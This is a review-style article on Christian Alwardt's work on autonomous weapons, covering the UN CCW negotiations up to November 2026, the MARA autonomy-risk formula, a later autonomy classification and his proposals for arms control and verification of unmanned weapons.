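# Christian Alwardt on autonomous weapons and arms control for military AI

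## Alwardt's career and the UN talks on autonomous weapons

Christian Alwardt is a German physicist who works on arms control and new military technology, especially weapons that operate with little or no human control. He studied physics, business administration and international relations at the University of Hamburg and graduated in physics. According to his university profile, *Dr. Christian Alwardt*, his diploma thesis dealt with atom trap trace analysis of krypton isotopes, a way of counting rare atoms one by one. Nuclear inspectors are interested in the technique because plants that separate plutonium release krypton-85. Alwardt later co-wrote a study for the German parliament's Office of Technology Assessment and joined the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg (IFSH) as a research associate. He earned his doctorate in natural sciences at CliSAP, a Hamburg research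 cluster on climate.

The fullest source on Alwardt's later career is *Dr Christian Alwardt*, a short biography from the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a NATO-accredited military think tank in Kalkar. He had worked in technology assessment since 2008, which means judging the consequences of a technology early enough to act on them. As of February 2022 he was a senior researcher at IFSH, in its project on arms control and emerging technologies, and headed a second project called "Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence as Game Changers?". He also advised ministries and sat on expert committees. His current post is uncertain. In 2026 IFSH's *Arms Control and Emerging Technologies* named thirteen participants in the arms control project, and Alwardt was not one of them. He may have left the institute or moved within it.

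IFSH studies peace and security and brings its findings to politicians and officials. In its arms control project, natural and social scientists work together on subjects ranging from weapons of mass destruction to verification, which means checking that states keep to an agreement. Germany's Federal Foreign Office has funded the project in two rounds since 2019. The same ministry represents Germany in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, a connection that is relevant when Alwardt judges German policy.

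Alwardt wrote most of his work on these weapons with co-authors. In 2015 he, Dickow, Dahlmann, Sauer and Schörnig proposed the Multidimensional Autonomy Risk Assessment (MARA), a formula for scoring weapons, and in 2016 he and Krüger published a scheme that separates automatic from autonomous systems. From 2018 he published articles on arms control, including *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems* for the centre in Kalkar. He then wrote about military AI, escalation and German policy, sometimes again with Schörnig.

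### Two weapons and three loops

An autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated it. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article on the law of armed conflict, treats this as the predominant definition and notes that the US Department of Defense uses a version of it. Campaigners call these weapons killer robots, while UN documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS.

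Weapons close to this description have existed for decades. The Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that navies mount on warships as a last defence against missiles. Its radar searches for incoming objects, its computer works out from speed and course whether one threatens the ship, and in automatic mode the gun opens fire by itself. The crew could hardly do this by hand, since a missile flying just above the waves leaves them only seconds. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft that carries a warhead. Its operators choose the kind of target and send it to an area where they expect air defences, but no one chooses the particular radar it attacks. It circles until its sensor picks up a radar signal, then dives into the transmitter.

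A Phalanx defends a small volume of air around a ship whose crew is watching, while a Harpy searches for targets far from the people who launched it, over ground where conditions may have changed since they planned the attack. Alwardt and Krüger call a system that works without human input automatic if its environment is predictable and autonomous if it is not.

Military writers usually describe the human role in terms of a loop, the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon fires only after a person approves the attack. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon goes through the cycle alone while a supervisor watches and can stop it, as the crew of a Phalanx does in automatic mode. A human is *out of* the loop when nobody approves the attack or is in a position to halt it, as with a Harpy over its search area.

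The terms are useful but imprecise. They describe how a weapon is used, and the same weapon can often switch between modes. They also don't specify how much time the human has to act. A supervisor with two seconds to overrule a gun is on the loop by definition, but it is doubtful how much that person controls. The central dispute in the UN talks from the start has been how much human control is enough, and at which point in the cycle.

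### What the Convention can do

Those talks take place mainly under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its full title refers to banning or restricting conventional weapons that states may judge "excessively injurious" or indiscriminate. The treaty therefore excludes nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and its grounds for acting against a weapon are humanitarian. The title does not mention arms races or the temptation to strike first, which are the usual concerns of arms control.

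The Convention provides a framework, and the actual rules are in five protocols that each state joins separately. They cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A binding rule on autonomous weapons would most naturally become a sixth protocol. The Convention's 128 parties (as of 2026) decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a proposal.

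The parties first discussed autonomous weapons at informal meetings of experts, held annually from 2014 to 2016, which could not make decisions. In 2016 the Fifth Review Conference, a large meeting that the parties hold roughly every five years, set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group began work in 2017. It was "open-ended", meaning that every party could take part, and it also worked by consensus. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. Alwardt wrote his explanation of why the talks had stalled in this period.

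In 2023 the parties gave the group a more definite task, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same text. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the Netherlands, as chair, presented a draft known as the rolling text and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 states that the draft was already a sufficient basis for negotiations. The UN General Assembly, in resolution 80/57, asked the parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations". The parties' annual meeting that November did little to speed up the work. It lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, and delegations skipped the general debate.

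### The text of September 2026

The group had until Friday, 4 September 2026, to adopt its report. That evening the chair, Robert in den Bosch, proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and the delegates adopted the report early on Saturday. After ten years, the group had agreed for the first time on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari analyses the states' wording. In paragraph 25, they describe such a system as weapons and other technology "operating together" that, in combination, can find, choose and attack a target, resulting in loss of life, without a human operator intervening. The December 2025 draft, in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), used the phrase "functionally integrated combination" and had no condition about loss of life at that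 point in the sentence.

The chair held that the new phrase about components means the same as the old one, but Sari doubts it. A launcher is functionally integrated with its missile because the missile cannot fly without it, while a weather station that feeds data to the battery is not, because the battery can fire without it. "Operating together" might cover both. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a second may confirm it and a third unit may fire, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. On a literal reading, Sari argues, a sensor could count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it can feed data to one, and states might then have to put it through the legal review that international law requires for new weapons.

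Before the adoption, the chair also put an interpretation on record, which appears in an automatic, unofficial United Nations transcript. Under this interpretation, the characterization depends on what a system can do, regardless of its designer's purpose or its primary function. The group had considered proposals to use those criteria but had not adopted them. A system can fall outside the characterization if personnel have themselves selected a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation, but it stays inside if they have only named a class of targets and the system determines which objects within it to attack.

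On this reading, the Harpy seems to be covered, at least where people are likely to die at the radar it hits, since its operators specify only a class of target. The Phalanx is harder to classify. It mostly shoots at missiles, which kills no one, but it can also hit a crewed aircraft, and the test is what a weapon can do. A state that wants to keep its ship defences out of a future treaty could therefore dispute whether the Phalanx is covered.

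The rest of the report calls for control and human judgment in the use of these weapons, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and clear responsibility. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) recounts that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version dropped references to design and development, as well as ethical considerations and the technical demands for predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Losing the technical terms matters for arms control because they were the part of the text that engineers could have turned into tests.

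States also disagreed about what the agreed report meant. Turkey joined the consensus but declared that the report must not become a step towards a binding instrument and that it obliges nobody to share source code or training data. The second reservation will be an obstacle for anyone who hopes to verify limits on software. A week later the parties met to prepare the Review Conference, and the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, shows wide disagreement. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion, with each state deciding its own forms of human control. Austria complained about fundamental last-minute changes and said that another mandate merely to deliberate would settle nothing. The United Kingdom and China both welcomed the report and asked for a new mandate that everyone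 could accept.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

By then 76 states supported negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch, and 70 of them were parties to the Convention, a majority of its 128. Halfway through the Review Conference, which began on 16 November, Stop Killer Robots gave a higher count in its bulletin *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Under a voting rule, that much support would probably have been enough to start negotiations.

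*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter that plainly favours a treaty, gives the most detailed account of what happened instead. The conference began with Russia blocking the agenda. Early in the week a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, which nobody could quite explain. During the night supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol" in stages. At about two in the morning the text on the screen was still "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both phrases had been removed.

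The parties agreed on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". It leaves open whether the instrument will be binding, and any state can veto the outcome. Less partisan accounts describe the result similarly. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the parties could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the watered-down result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Løvold concludes that states serious about rules will have to pursue them outside the Convention. That may be right, but a treaty made elsewhere would probably not include the states that build the most advanced weapons.

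### Whether such weapons are already in use

In a 2018 article, Alwardt held that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, but recent sources write as if they do. An AFP report in The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), states that countries are already developing and using weapons that can select targets and apply force on their own. Human Rights Watch refers to growing reports of their use on the battlefield. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* treats "existing or near-future" autonomous weapons as a practical matter for military lawyers.

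None of this quite refutes Alwardt. Neither AFP nor Human Rights Watch names a weapon, a place or a date. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, said after the Review Conference that autonomous weapons technology, "including AI in the targeting cycle", is on the battlefield, but that phrase also covers software that proposes targets to a human who then decides. Much also depends on how autonomous weapons are defined. Under the 2026 capability test, a Harpy is very likely an autonomous weapon, and it was in service long before 2018. Under a stricter test, which requires a machine to cope without help in unpredictable surroundings, the 2018 claim was reasonable, and these general reports give too little detail to show that it is no longer true. Better reporting would only partly help, since an outside observer who sees a drone hit a vehicle usually cannot tell whether a person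 approved the strike.

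## Measuring how autonomous a weapon is, 2015 to 2016

A yes-or-no definition of autonomous weapons has to either include or exclude the Harpy, and people disagree about where to draw the line. In December 2015, Alwardt and four co-authors, who worked at institutes in Berlin, Munich and Frankfurt, instead used a formula to give each weapon a number. The formula appears in *First Steps towards a Multidimensional Autonomy Risk Assessment (MARA) in Weapons Systems* (Dickow, Dahlmann and colleagues, 2015), a working paper that the Berlin institute published without reviewing it. Germany's Federal Foreign Office helped fund the research.

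The five authors regarded autonomy as a matter of degree and considered an either-or distinction between "automatic" and "autonomous" obsolete. They used "risk" to mean a combination of how little control people keep and how much the weapon can do in combat, because both affect international security. On a measure of control alone, a tiny robot and a long-range bomber would score the same if neither had an operator.

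### The MARA formula

MARA uses fourteen characteristics, which the paper calls vectors. Each gets a score from 1 to 10, and they fall into five groups:

- Physical characteristics (V_P): range, speed, and how long the system can stay active without maintenance.
- Armament (V_A): the range of the weapon, its lethal radius, and the number of shots multiplied by their chance of success.
- Human relevance (V_H): a single score for human control, which rises as control falls. A remotely piloted system gets 1. At 5 the machine recognizes a target and a person does the rest, at 8 a person only has a veto, and at 10 there is no human control.
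- Information processing (V_IP): how much of its surroundings the system's sensors cover, how many kinds of sensor it has, how well it navigates (V_IP3), and how abstract an order it can carry out (V_IP4). A system that needs a laser spot on its target scores 2 on the last of these, and one that sets strategic priorities scores 10.
- Exposure to hacking (V_E): the distance from which someone could attack the communication link, how widely the signal spreads, and how weak the encryption is.

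The formula adds up all the scores and then counts three of them again, *n* times, to give autonomy more weight:

$$\text{MARA} = V_P + V_A + V_H + V_{IP} + V_E + n\,(V_H + V_{IP3} + V_{IP4})$$

The maximum score is 140 + 30 = 170 points with *n* = 1, which the authors recommend, and 200 with *n* = 2. They convert the result into a percentage of the maximum and suggest examining any system that scores 50% or more for possible regulation. They call this threshold "as simple as it is arbitrary" and leave politicians to set the actual limit.

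The Harpy, for example, gets 13 points for its physical characteristics, 11 for armament, 9 for lack of human control, 12 for information processing and 20 for exposure, which makes 65. Three scores count twice, which adds another 9 points for lack of human control, 3 for navigation and 3 for mission goals, since the Harpy can recognize a source of radar signals but not much else. The total is 80, or 47.1%.

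The table lists all eleven test cases. The values for *n* = 2 are unpublished but follow from the paper's scores.

| System | Sum of the 14 scores | Three autonomy scores | MARA, *n* = 1 | MARA, *n* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLASS drone (extrapolated) | 87 | 20 | 107 (62.9%) | 127 (63.5%) |
| Robot insects, swarm (hypothetical) | 76 | 25 | 101 (59.4%) | 126 (63.0%) |
| Robot insect, single (hypothetical) | 67 | 23 | 90 (52.9%) | 113 (56.5%) |
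| Eurofighter (piloted) | 76 | 7 | 83 (48.8%) | 90 (45.0%) |
| CARACaS boats, swarm | 64 | 17 | 81 (47.6%) | 98 (49.0%) |
| Harpy | 65 | 15 | 80 (47.1%) | 95 (47.5%) |
| Reaper drone | 65 | 7 | 72 (42.4%) | 79 (39.5%) |
| Guardium ground vehicle | 60 | 10 | 70 (41.2%) | 80 (40.0%) |
| CARACaS boat, single | 55 | 11 | 66 (38.8%) | 77 (38.5%) |
| Phalanx | 48 | 13 | 61 (35.9%) | 74 (37.0%) |
| Antipersonnel mine | 30 | 12 | 42 (24.7%) | 54 (27.0%) |

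The Reaper is an American drone that a crew flies by remote control. UCLASS was a US Navy programme for a carrier-based drone. The authors extrapolated it into a stealthy combat aircraft that chooses targets from fairly abstract orders. This aircraft scores 35 points more than the Reaper, 32 of them for weaker human control and better information processing. The two aircraft hardly differ on the scales for speed, range and armament.

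The Eurofighter, a fighter jet with a pilot on board, served to test whether the formula gives sensible results outside its intended scope. The jet's total is high because its assistance systems combine sensor data and rank threats for the pilot. If its control score rose from 1 to the Harpy's 9 and nothing else changed, its total would be 99 points, or 58%.

### Weights, estimates and a landmine

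The Harpy and the Reaper both have 65 points before the extra weighting, and their final eight-point gap comes entirely from counting three scores twice. A measure of autonomy ought to separate them clearly, because the Harpy chooses which radar to attack while the Reaper has a crew at the controls.

The ranking depends on *n*. The piloted Eurofighter ranks above the Harpy with *n* = 1 but below it with *n* = 2. With *n* = 3, the swarm of boats gets 115 of 230 points, which is exactly the 50% threshold. The paper presents *n* as a way to rebalance the results but gives no method for finding its correct value. However, the same three systems score above 50% with both *n* = 1 and *n* = 2.

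The landmine is a harder case for MARA because it gets the worst possible score for human control but the lowest total. Its total is low because it can't move, barely senses anything and has no communication link. On the three autonomy scores alone, it has 12 points out of 30, while the Reaper and the Eurofighter have 7 each. Adding the scores for range, sensors and exposure reverses that order. Dickow and colleagues anticipated this problem and wrote that the low score does not make the mine harmless, since international law bans it for good reasons. They also judged the overall ranking plausible because it matched their impression of how technically sophisticated the systems are. MARA is probably closer to a measure of sophistication than of danger.

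Because the formula simply adds points, it also cannot account for encryption mattering less on a cable. Phalanx gets 10 of its 61 points for unencrypted communication, although the paper describes a hard-wired link that a distant attacker could not reach. Autonomy both raises and lowers the total, since a weapon that needs no radio link is under less human control but is also less exposed to hacking.

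Many of the scores are estimates because militaries keep the relevant data secret, and some don't fit the paper's own figures. For example, a Harpy with a range of 500 km and a top speed of 185 km/h needs more than two and a half hours to fly that far, but its endurance score corresponds to less than an hour. This discrepancy lowers its score by only one point. The scores of the three systems above the threshold are more uncertain, because none of these systems existed and their scores rest on assumptions about future AI.

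The paper nevertheless took the absence of fielded weapons above 50% as a sign that the threshold was plausible, because most people agreed at the time that lethal autonomous weapons did not exist yet. This reasoning is close to circular. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argue that nobody should design a definition to ensure that the thing it describes does not yet exist, and they criticize an earlier British definition for this. The same objection applies to the 50% threshold, though the paper offered it only tentatively.

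The paper also contains several errors, though they don't change which systems cross the threshold. It equates 50% with 90 or 105 points, when the correct figures are 85 and 100. One table gives the mine 27.71% instead of 24.7%, and the summary mentions fifteen characteristics where the text has fourteen.

The authors answer most of these objections in the paper itself. They call their scores disputable, warn against misreading the numbers as precise, and consider eleven systems too few for firm conclusions. They wanted other researchers to enter better data, and they did not think numbers could replace political will. This is a good defence of MARA as a worksheet, because every score is in print and anyone can change one and recalculate. It is a weaker defence of their claim that MARA was "the most sophisticated, rigorous and readily applicable framework" to date.

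### Control and environment

In February 2016, Alwardt returned to the distinction that he and his MARA co-authors had called obsolete two months earlier. *Autonomy of Weapon Systems* (Alwardt and Krüger 2016), written with a lieutenant colonel working at IFSH, starts from existing definitions, citing Human Rights Watch's three loops and a five-level scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. On Sharkey's first level, a person selects the target and starts the attack. On the second, a program suggests targets, and on the third, it selects one but needs approval. On the fourth, a person has limited time to veto the attack, and on the fifth, the program attacks without human involvement.

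Both scales measure how much human input a weapon still needs. Alwardt and Krüger object that this cannot distinguish a machine that merely follows programmed instructions from one that copes on its own, because neither needs human input while it runs. They take the missing criterion from a 2013 report by Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. Heyns distinguishes automatic systems, such as household appliances, which work in a structured and predictable environment, from autonomous systems, which can function in an open and changing one.

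Alwardt and Krüger combined the two ideas in a grid. It has eight cells but only seven levels, because a system under total human control is "human-operated" wherever it falls in the grid.

| Human control | Predictable environment | Unpredictable environment |
|---|---|---|
| Total | human-operated | human-operated |
| Partial | partially automatic | partially autonomous |
| Supervised | human-supervised automatic | human-supervised autonomous |
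| None | automatic | autonomous |

Many earlier schemes did not distinguish supervision from no control, on the assumption that supervision works poorly in practice. Alwardt and Krüger kept the distinction because diplomats in Geneva were discussing human supervision at the time. However, their definitions overlap somewhat. A supervised system may perform "all or parts" of the process, so one that performs only parts of it fits two rows.

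They did not place any weapons in this grid. A Phalanx in automatic mode would presumably be human-supervised automatic, provided the sea around the ship counts as predictable. A mine is little more than a pressure switch, but one in a field that anyone may cross is autonomous by the grid's wording, because it works without human input in an unpredictable place.

Their second model deals with this by adding a third axis, "system intelligence", the ability to sense and assess a situation. It runs from 1, for simple yes-or-no sensing, to 7, for a system that has taught itself to judge all complex situations as a human operator would. The four values on the control axis are total control, partial control, supervision and no control. The four on the environment axis are static operation within a fixed perimeter, mobile operation on a battlefield, a contested environment and a civilian environment.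 They estimated values for four weapons as examples.

| System | Environment (1–4) | Lack of human control (1–4) | System intelligence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper | 2, 3 or 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Antipersonnel mine | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Phalanx | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Cruise missile | 2, 3 or 4 | 1 | 3 |

The cruise missile counts as fully under human control because people fix its actions in advance. This seems to conflict with the first half of the paper, which classes systems that follow programmed instructions as automatic. But someone has chosen the missile's target, which makes it different from a mine, whose victim nobody has chosen.

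Alwardt and Krüger plot each weapon as a point in a three-dimensional space, or as several points if it operates in different environments, rather than adding the three values together. They suppose that this space contains a "problem domain", a region where using a weapon may conflict with law or other norms. Their example is an unintelligent system acting on its own in a complex civilian environment. They draw the region as a hypothetical shape without specifying its boundaries. Because the environment is one of the axes, the same weapon can be inside the region on one mission and outside it on another, whereas its MARA score doesn't depend on where it is used.

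The two papers also treat intelligence in opposite ways. Better sensors and judgment raise a weapon's risk score in MARA, whereas a lack of intelligence is part of what makes a weapon problematic in the three-axis model. Both can be right because they concern different dangers. An intelligent weapon may alarm rival states and encourage an arms race, while a crude one is more likely to hit the wrong person, and a single total score conceals this difference.

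Landmines are also a problem for the three-axis model. A mine seems to fit the description of an unintelligent system acting alone, and many mines lie where civilians walk. Yet the authors give it an environment value of 1, the furthest from a civilian setting on the axis, because it stays in one place. The axis mixes up whether a weapon moves with how complicated its surroundings are.

Phalanx's rating depends heavily on the choice of scale. MARA gives it 9 out of 10 for control, which means that a person can only abort the whole mission. Alwardt and Krüger give it 3 out of 4, for supervision with the ability to override or abort. MARA's 8, a human veto, seems to fit a gun whose crew can stop it at least as well, and would lower its total from 61 to 59. MARA also gives the Harpy a 9, although no crew watches over it as one does over Phalanx. Phalanx gets only 1 out of 10 for navigation and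 3 for mission goals in MARA, but Alwardt and Krüger give it the same intelligence value as the Reaper.

Alwardt and Krüger concede that nobody will be able to draw a sharp line between automatic and autonomous weapons. The level of automation depends more on software and source code than on particular hardware, which they say makes arms programmes in this field hard to supervise. They still consider a better understanding of autonomy a precondition for an agreement to regulate these weapons before anyone deploys them. The wording that states agreed in September 2026 doesn't require a decision about how predictable a weapon's surroundings are.

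### Later assessments by several factors

MARA's problem of how to choose the weights remains. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes a score for human control with weights of 0.30 for the ability to override a system, 0.25 each for understanding it and predicting its actions, and 0.10 each for having time to intervene and being able to audit decisions afterwards. These weights are only illustrative, and a search found no published expert judgments on how to weight the five factors.

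Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, adapt a method from climate research. They look at the hazard a weapon creates, the people and things exposed to it, how vulnerable these are, and what measures exist to limit the harm. Several of their hazards, such as range, payload and lack of supervision, resemble MARA's characteristics. Their method also covers who lives near the target, which MARA leaves out. They then rate the severity and likelihood of harm and assign one of four risk levels, from negligible to extreme.

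Blanchard and colleagues worried that different regulators could rate the same weapon differently, so they proposed recording the quality of the evidence. A targeting error that looks unlikely on weak evidence may deserve the same rating as a more likely failure that is much better understood. Applying this approach to MARA would have marked the figures for UCLASS and the robot insects as far less certain than those for Phalanx. Blanchard and colleagues also declined to put numbers on legal principles, because the numbers can seem arbitrary. They wrote that no framework for assessing the risks of autonomous weapons existed, which suggests that MARA had not become a standard tool.

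Other researchers doubt that the whole weapon is the right thing to assess. Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, point out that designers can add autonomous functions to almost any weapon. Some functions, such as path planning, are mostly uncontroversial, unlike recognizing a person's face to attack them. They propose a public database of each capability's uses, programming methods and known risks, and a more detailed, probably secret database for each weapon. The second would also record how the weapon's functions interact, which a sum of separate scores cannot show.

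Lundgren and Wood come closer to Alwardt and Krüger's second model. They treat autonomy as a sliding scale and start from a broad definition. Users can then add the level of autonomy, the functions it covers, the class of target, mobility or swarming as needed. These features are not added up into a total. The disadvantage is that somebody must still choose which features count in a treaty.

Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) propose a much simpler test in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*. They want extra oversight for any system that cannot work without machine learning, with the risks this brings, and that uses it to help select targets or apply force, even under human supervision. A program that only recommends targets to an officer could need extra oversight, while the Harpy would not, because it tracks radar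 signals in a simple, predictable way.

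## Proposals for limits and how to verify them, 2018 to 2021

By 2018, states had been discussing autonomous weapons for four years without agreeing on any limits. In *Internationale Rüstungskontrollbemühungen zu autonomen Waffensystemen* (2018), Alwardt and Polle gave three reasons for this: states had no common definition of these weapons, understood the technology poorly, and paid little attention to its effects on international security.

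Governments contributed to the confusion over definitions. A 2012 British concept note used "unmanned air system" for both autonomous and highly automated systems, and a 2017 US Army strategy put robotic and autonomous systems under one abbreviation. Alwardt and Polle also noticed that governments increasingly avoided the term "autonomous weapon system" in their strategy papers, possibly because part of the public strongly rejects "killer robots".

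In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer (2021), who had worked with Alwardt on MARA, disagrees about how much the missing definition mattered. Sauer thinks that trying to define these weapons was a mistake from the start and that some governments complained about the lack of a definition to justify delay. Later events mostly support this view. In 2025 SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, still found states divided on definitions. A year later the states agreed on a characterization but still could not agree to negotiate binding rules.

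Part of the technical obstacle was a lack of facts. Some delegates wanted to begin with the military capabilities of autonomous weapons, while others replied that this was hardly possible for weapons that did not exist yet. Militaries, governments and campaigners had very different expectations, and Alwardt and Polle found little research behind most of them. They also noted that a weapon's abilities come from sensors, software, satellite navigation and communications working together. Nobody could measure how much each part contributes, so negotiators did not know which part to limit.

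Alwardt and Polle noted that no international forum dealt specifically with the arms races or instability that these weapons could cause, since the Convention's concerns are mainly humanitarian. The physicist Jürgen Altmann reads the Convention a little more broadly, pointing out in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum Thema „Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems“* (2019), a statement for the German parliament, that its preamble also mentions ending the arms race and building confidence between states. Alwardt and Polle suspected that some states avoided discussing security because they wanted to keep the technology's military and economic advantages. They didn't expect better arguments to overcome these states' resistance directly, but thought such arguments might persuade others. About thirty countries wanted binding rules in 2019, and support has more than doubled since then, although it is hard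 to tell how much arguments about security contributed.

### Why counting fails

In January 2021, the centre in Kalkar published Alwardt's *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems* as a chapter in a book on defence against drones. Alwardt wrote it alone and drew on his 2019 German chapter. The 2021 chapter covers all armed systems without a crew on board, including remotely controlled ones.

Traditional arms control limits the number, type or location of weapons, and inspectors check compliance by finding and counting the weapons. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, for example, did this for tanks and combat aircraft. This works for tanks because inspectors can recognize them, but an unmanned aircraft is often harder to classify. A high payload used to suggest a military purpose, but civilian drones now carry heavy loads for research and freight. Owners can also remove weapons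 and replace software, so an inspection only shows how a system is configured that day. Alwardt concludes that it will be impossible to be certain that some systems are military until someone uses them in an attack.

Software makes the problem worse because two physically identical drones can differ only in whether the on-board computer needs a human command to fire. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how the parties to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could not tell the drones apart this way because software emits no such signal.

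Examining the software itself might help, but Alwardt doubts that many states would agree to it. They treat their weapons as "black boxes" in arms control and do not let outsiders see how they work. Examining many systems this way would also take too long.

Even full access would not be enough for verification. Lück (2019), in *Lernende Künstliche Intelligenz in der Rüstungskontrolle*, uses "black box" in a different sense, for machine-learning systems whose rules consist of thousands or millions of parameters that people struggle to interpret. A state could also install different software as soon as the inspectors left, as Altmann (2024) points out in *Verification Is Possible*.

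### Alwardt's options

Alwardt first suggested using existing treaties. Most of them do not distinguish between crewed and unmanned weapons, so in theory they cover an unmanned tank or bomber, and states could remove any doubt by saying so. He expected this to work only for systems that fit a familiar category. He also wanted unmanned carriers considered in talks on extending or replacing New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. It expired in February 2026 without a successor.

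For other systems, states could limit *military potential*, meaning what a system can do in combat. Inspectors would assess its speed, agility and range, the weapons it can carry, special features such as stealth or armour, and its degree of automation. Since states probably won't let inspectors take a system apart, they would examine it from outside and watch its owner demonstrate it, following an internationally agreed review process. Alwardt concedes that this would produce only rough estimates, give no reliable information about software, and leave much room for deception, since an owner could switch off a capability during the inspection. Inspectors might also have to examine a very large number of systems individually.

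He adds that it is unclear how anyone would calculate military potential, although he co-wrote MARA, which scored many of the same features. The chapter cites MARA only as preliminary work that might help to describe the factors in a scenario, so he apparently did not consider its formula ready for use in a treaty.

Alwardt considers international *rules of engagement* a particularly attractive addition. Armed forces already use such rules to tell their troops when they may use force. He distinguishes spatial, operational and capability restrictions. States could agree to keep unmanned weapons out of cities, to slow down machine decisions in operations where speed is dangerous, or to reserve certain analyses and decisions for people. These rules apply to how a state uses a weapon, so they don't depend on whether an aircraft began as a civilian model or on how its autonomy is defined. However,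 there is no proven way to check whether states follow them.

Another approach targets key components. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among exporting countries, lists parts and subsystems for missiles and drones whose export its members restrict or refuse. Arms control could similarly focus on a few parts that a dangerous weapon cannot work without. Alwardt says only that this would help if someone could identify such parts. The best candidates are sensors and other hardware, because software is easy to copy.

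His proposal for an international *export monitoring system* rests on the same idea. It would track sales of dual-use components, which have both civilian and military uses. If one buyer acquired a critical combination, other states could take this as a sign of a weapons programme and restrict further exports. States would first have to agree which weapons to regulate and which combinations are critical. Alwardt warns that export controls lose legitimacy if they do not apply equally to all nations. He also observes that commercial interest in selling drones was already eroding existing controls.

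*Preventive arms control* would stop a weapon before anyone fields it. States would study the likely effects of a technology early and then restrict its research and development. The Convention's ban on blinding lasers is the usual precedent. Alwardt thinks prevention requires people to be widely aware of the risks and all parties to believe they gain from restraint. This is difficult because, as he and Polle wrote in 2018, states have to judge abilities and effects that nobody can clearly foresee. Sauer adds that militaries could give up blinding lasers, an exotic niche weapon, without losing much, whereas they expect autonomy to improve almost everything they do.

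Alwardt suggests that, as long as reliable verification is lacking, states developing or operating unmanned weapons voluntarily disclose information about them to build confidence and keep talks going. This is the easiest of his proposals to carry out, but also the easiest to abuse, since each state decides what to reveal.

### Scenarios instead of definitions

In the 2021 chapter, Alwardt calls the search for generally accepted definitions of "autonomy" and "human control" apparently hopeless. He proposes that states discuss concrete scenarios instead, using four factors:

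- F1: the technical capability of the weapon, including its software and supporting infrastructure;
- F2: the operational context, especially the aim of the mission;
- F3: the complexity of the environment;
- F4: the level of human control, for example over steering, assessing the situation or choosing targets.

States would assess each factor for a given weapon, weigh the factors against one another, and regulate the combinations that cause legal, ethical or security problems. The method develops the three-axis model that Alwardt and Krüger published in 2016. In 2018 Alwardt and Polle had suggested grouping weapons by technical capability, intended environment and remaining human control, and the newer method adds the operational context.

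Alwardt's example is a weapon with simple sensors and little computing power (F1) that has to find and eliminate enemies (F2) in a city (F3) while nobody operates or monitors it (F4). He asks whether this combination is problematic and which rules could prevent it, but leaves both questions to his readers. The combination seems clearly problematic, because the weapon has to tell fighters from civilians in a place full of both, it lacks the means to do so, and no person can correct it.

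Rules based on these factors could keep the weapon out of cities, limit it to a task its sensors can handle, require better sensors, or put an operator in charge. Better sensors alone would still leave a machine deciding whom to kill, which many people reject on ethical grounds however accurate the machine is.

Sauer uses two examples to argue that the necessary human control depends on the circumstances, and both fit Alwardt's factors.

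| Factor | Alwardt's example | Sauer's frigate | Sauer's tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical capability | simple sensors, little computing power | defence system designed to fire only at anti-ship missiles | AI-enabled gun that speeds up targeting |
| Operational context | find and eliminate enemies | protect the ship for brief periods | ground combat |
| Environment | city | uncluttered sea | city |
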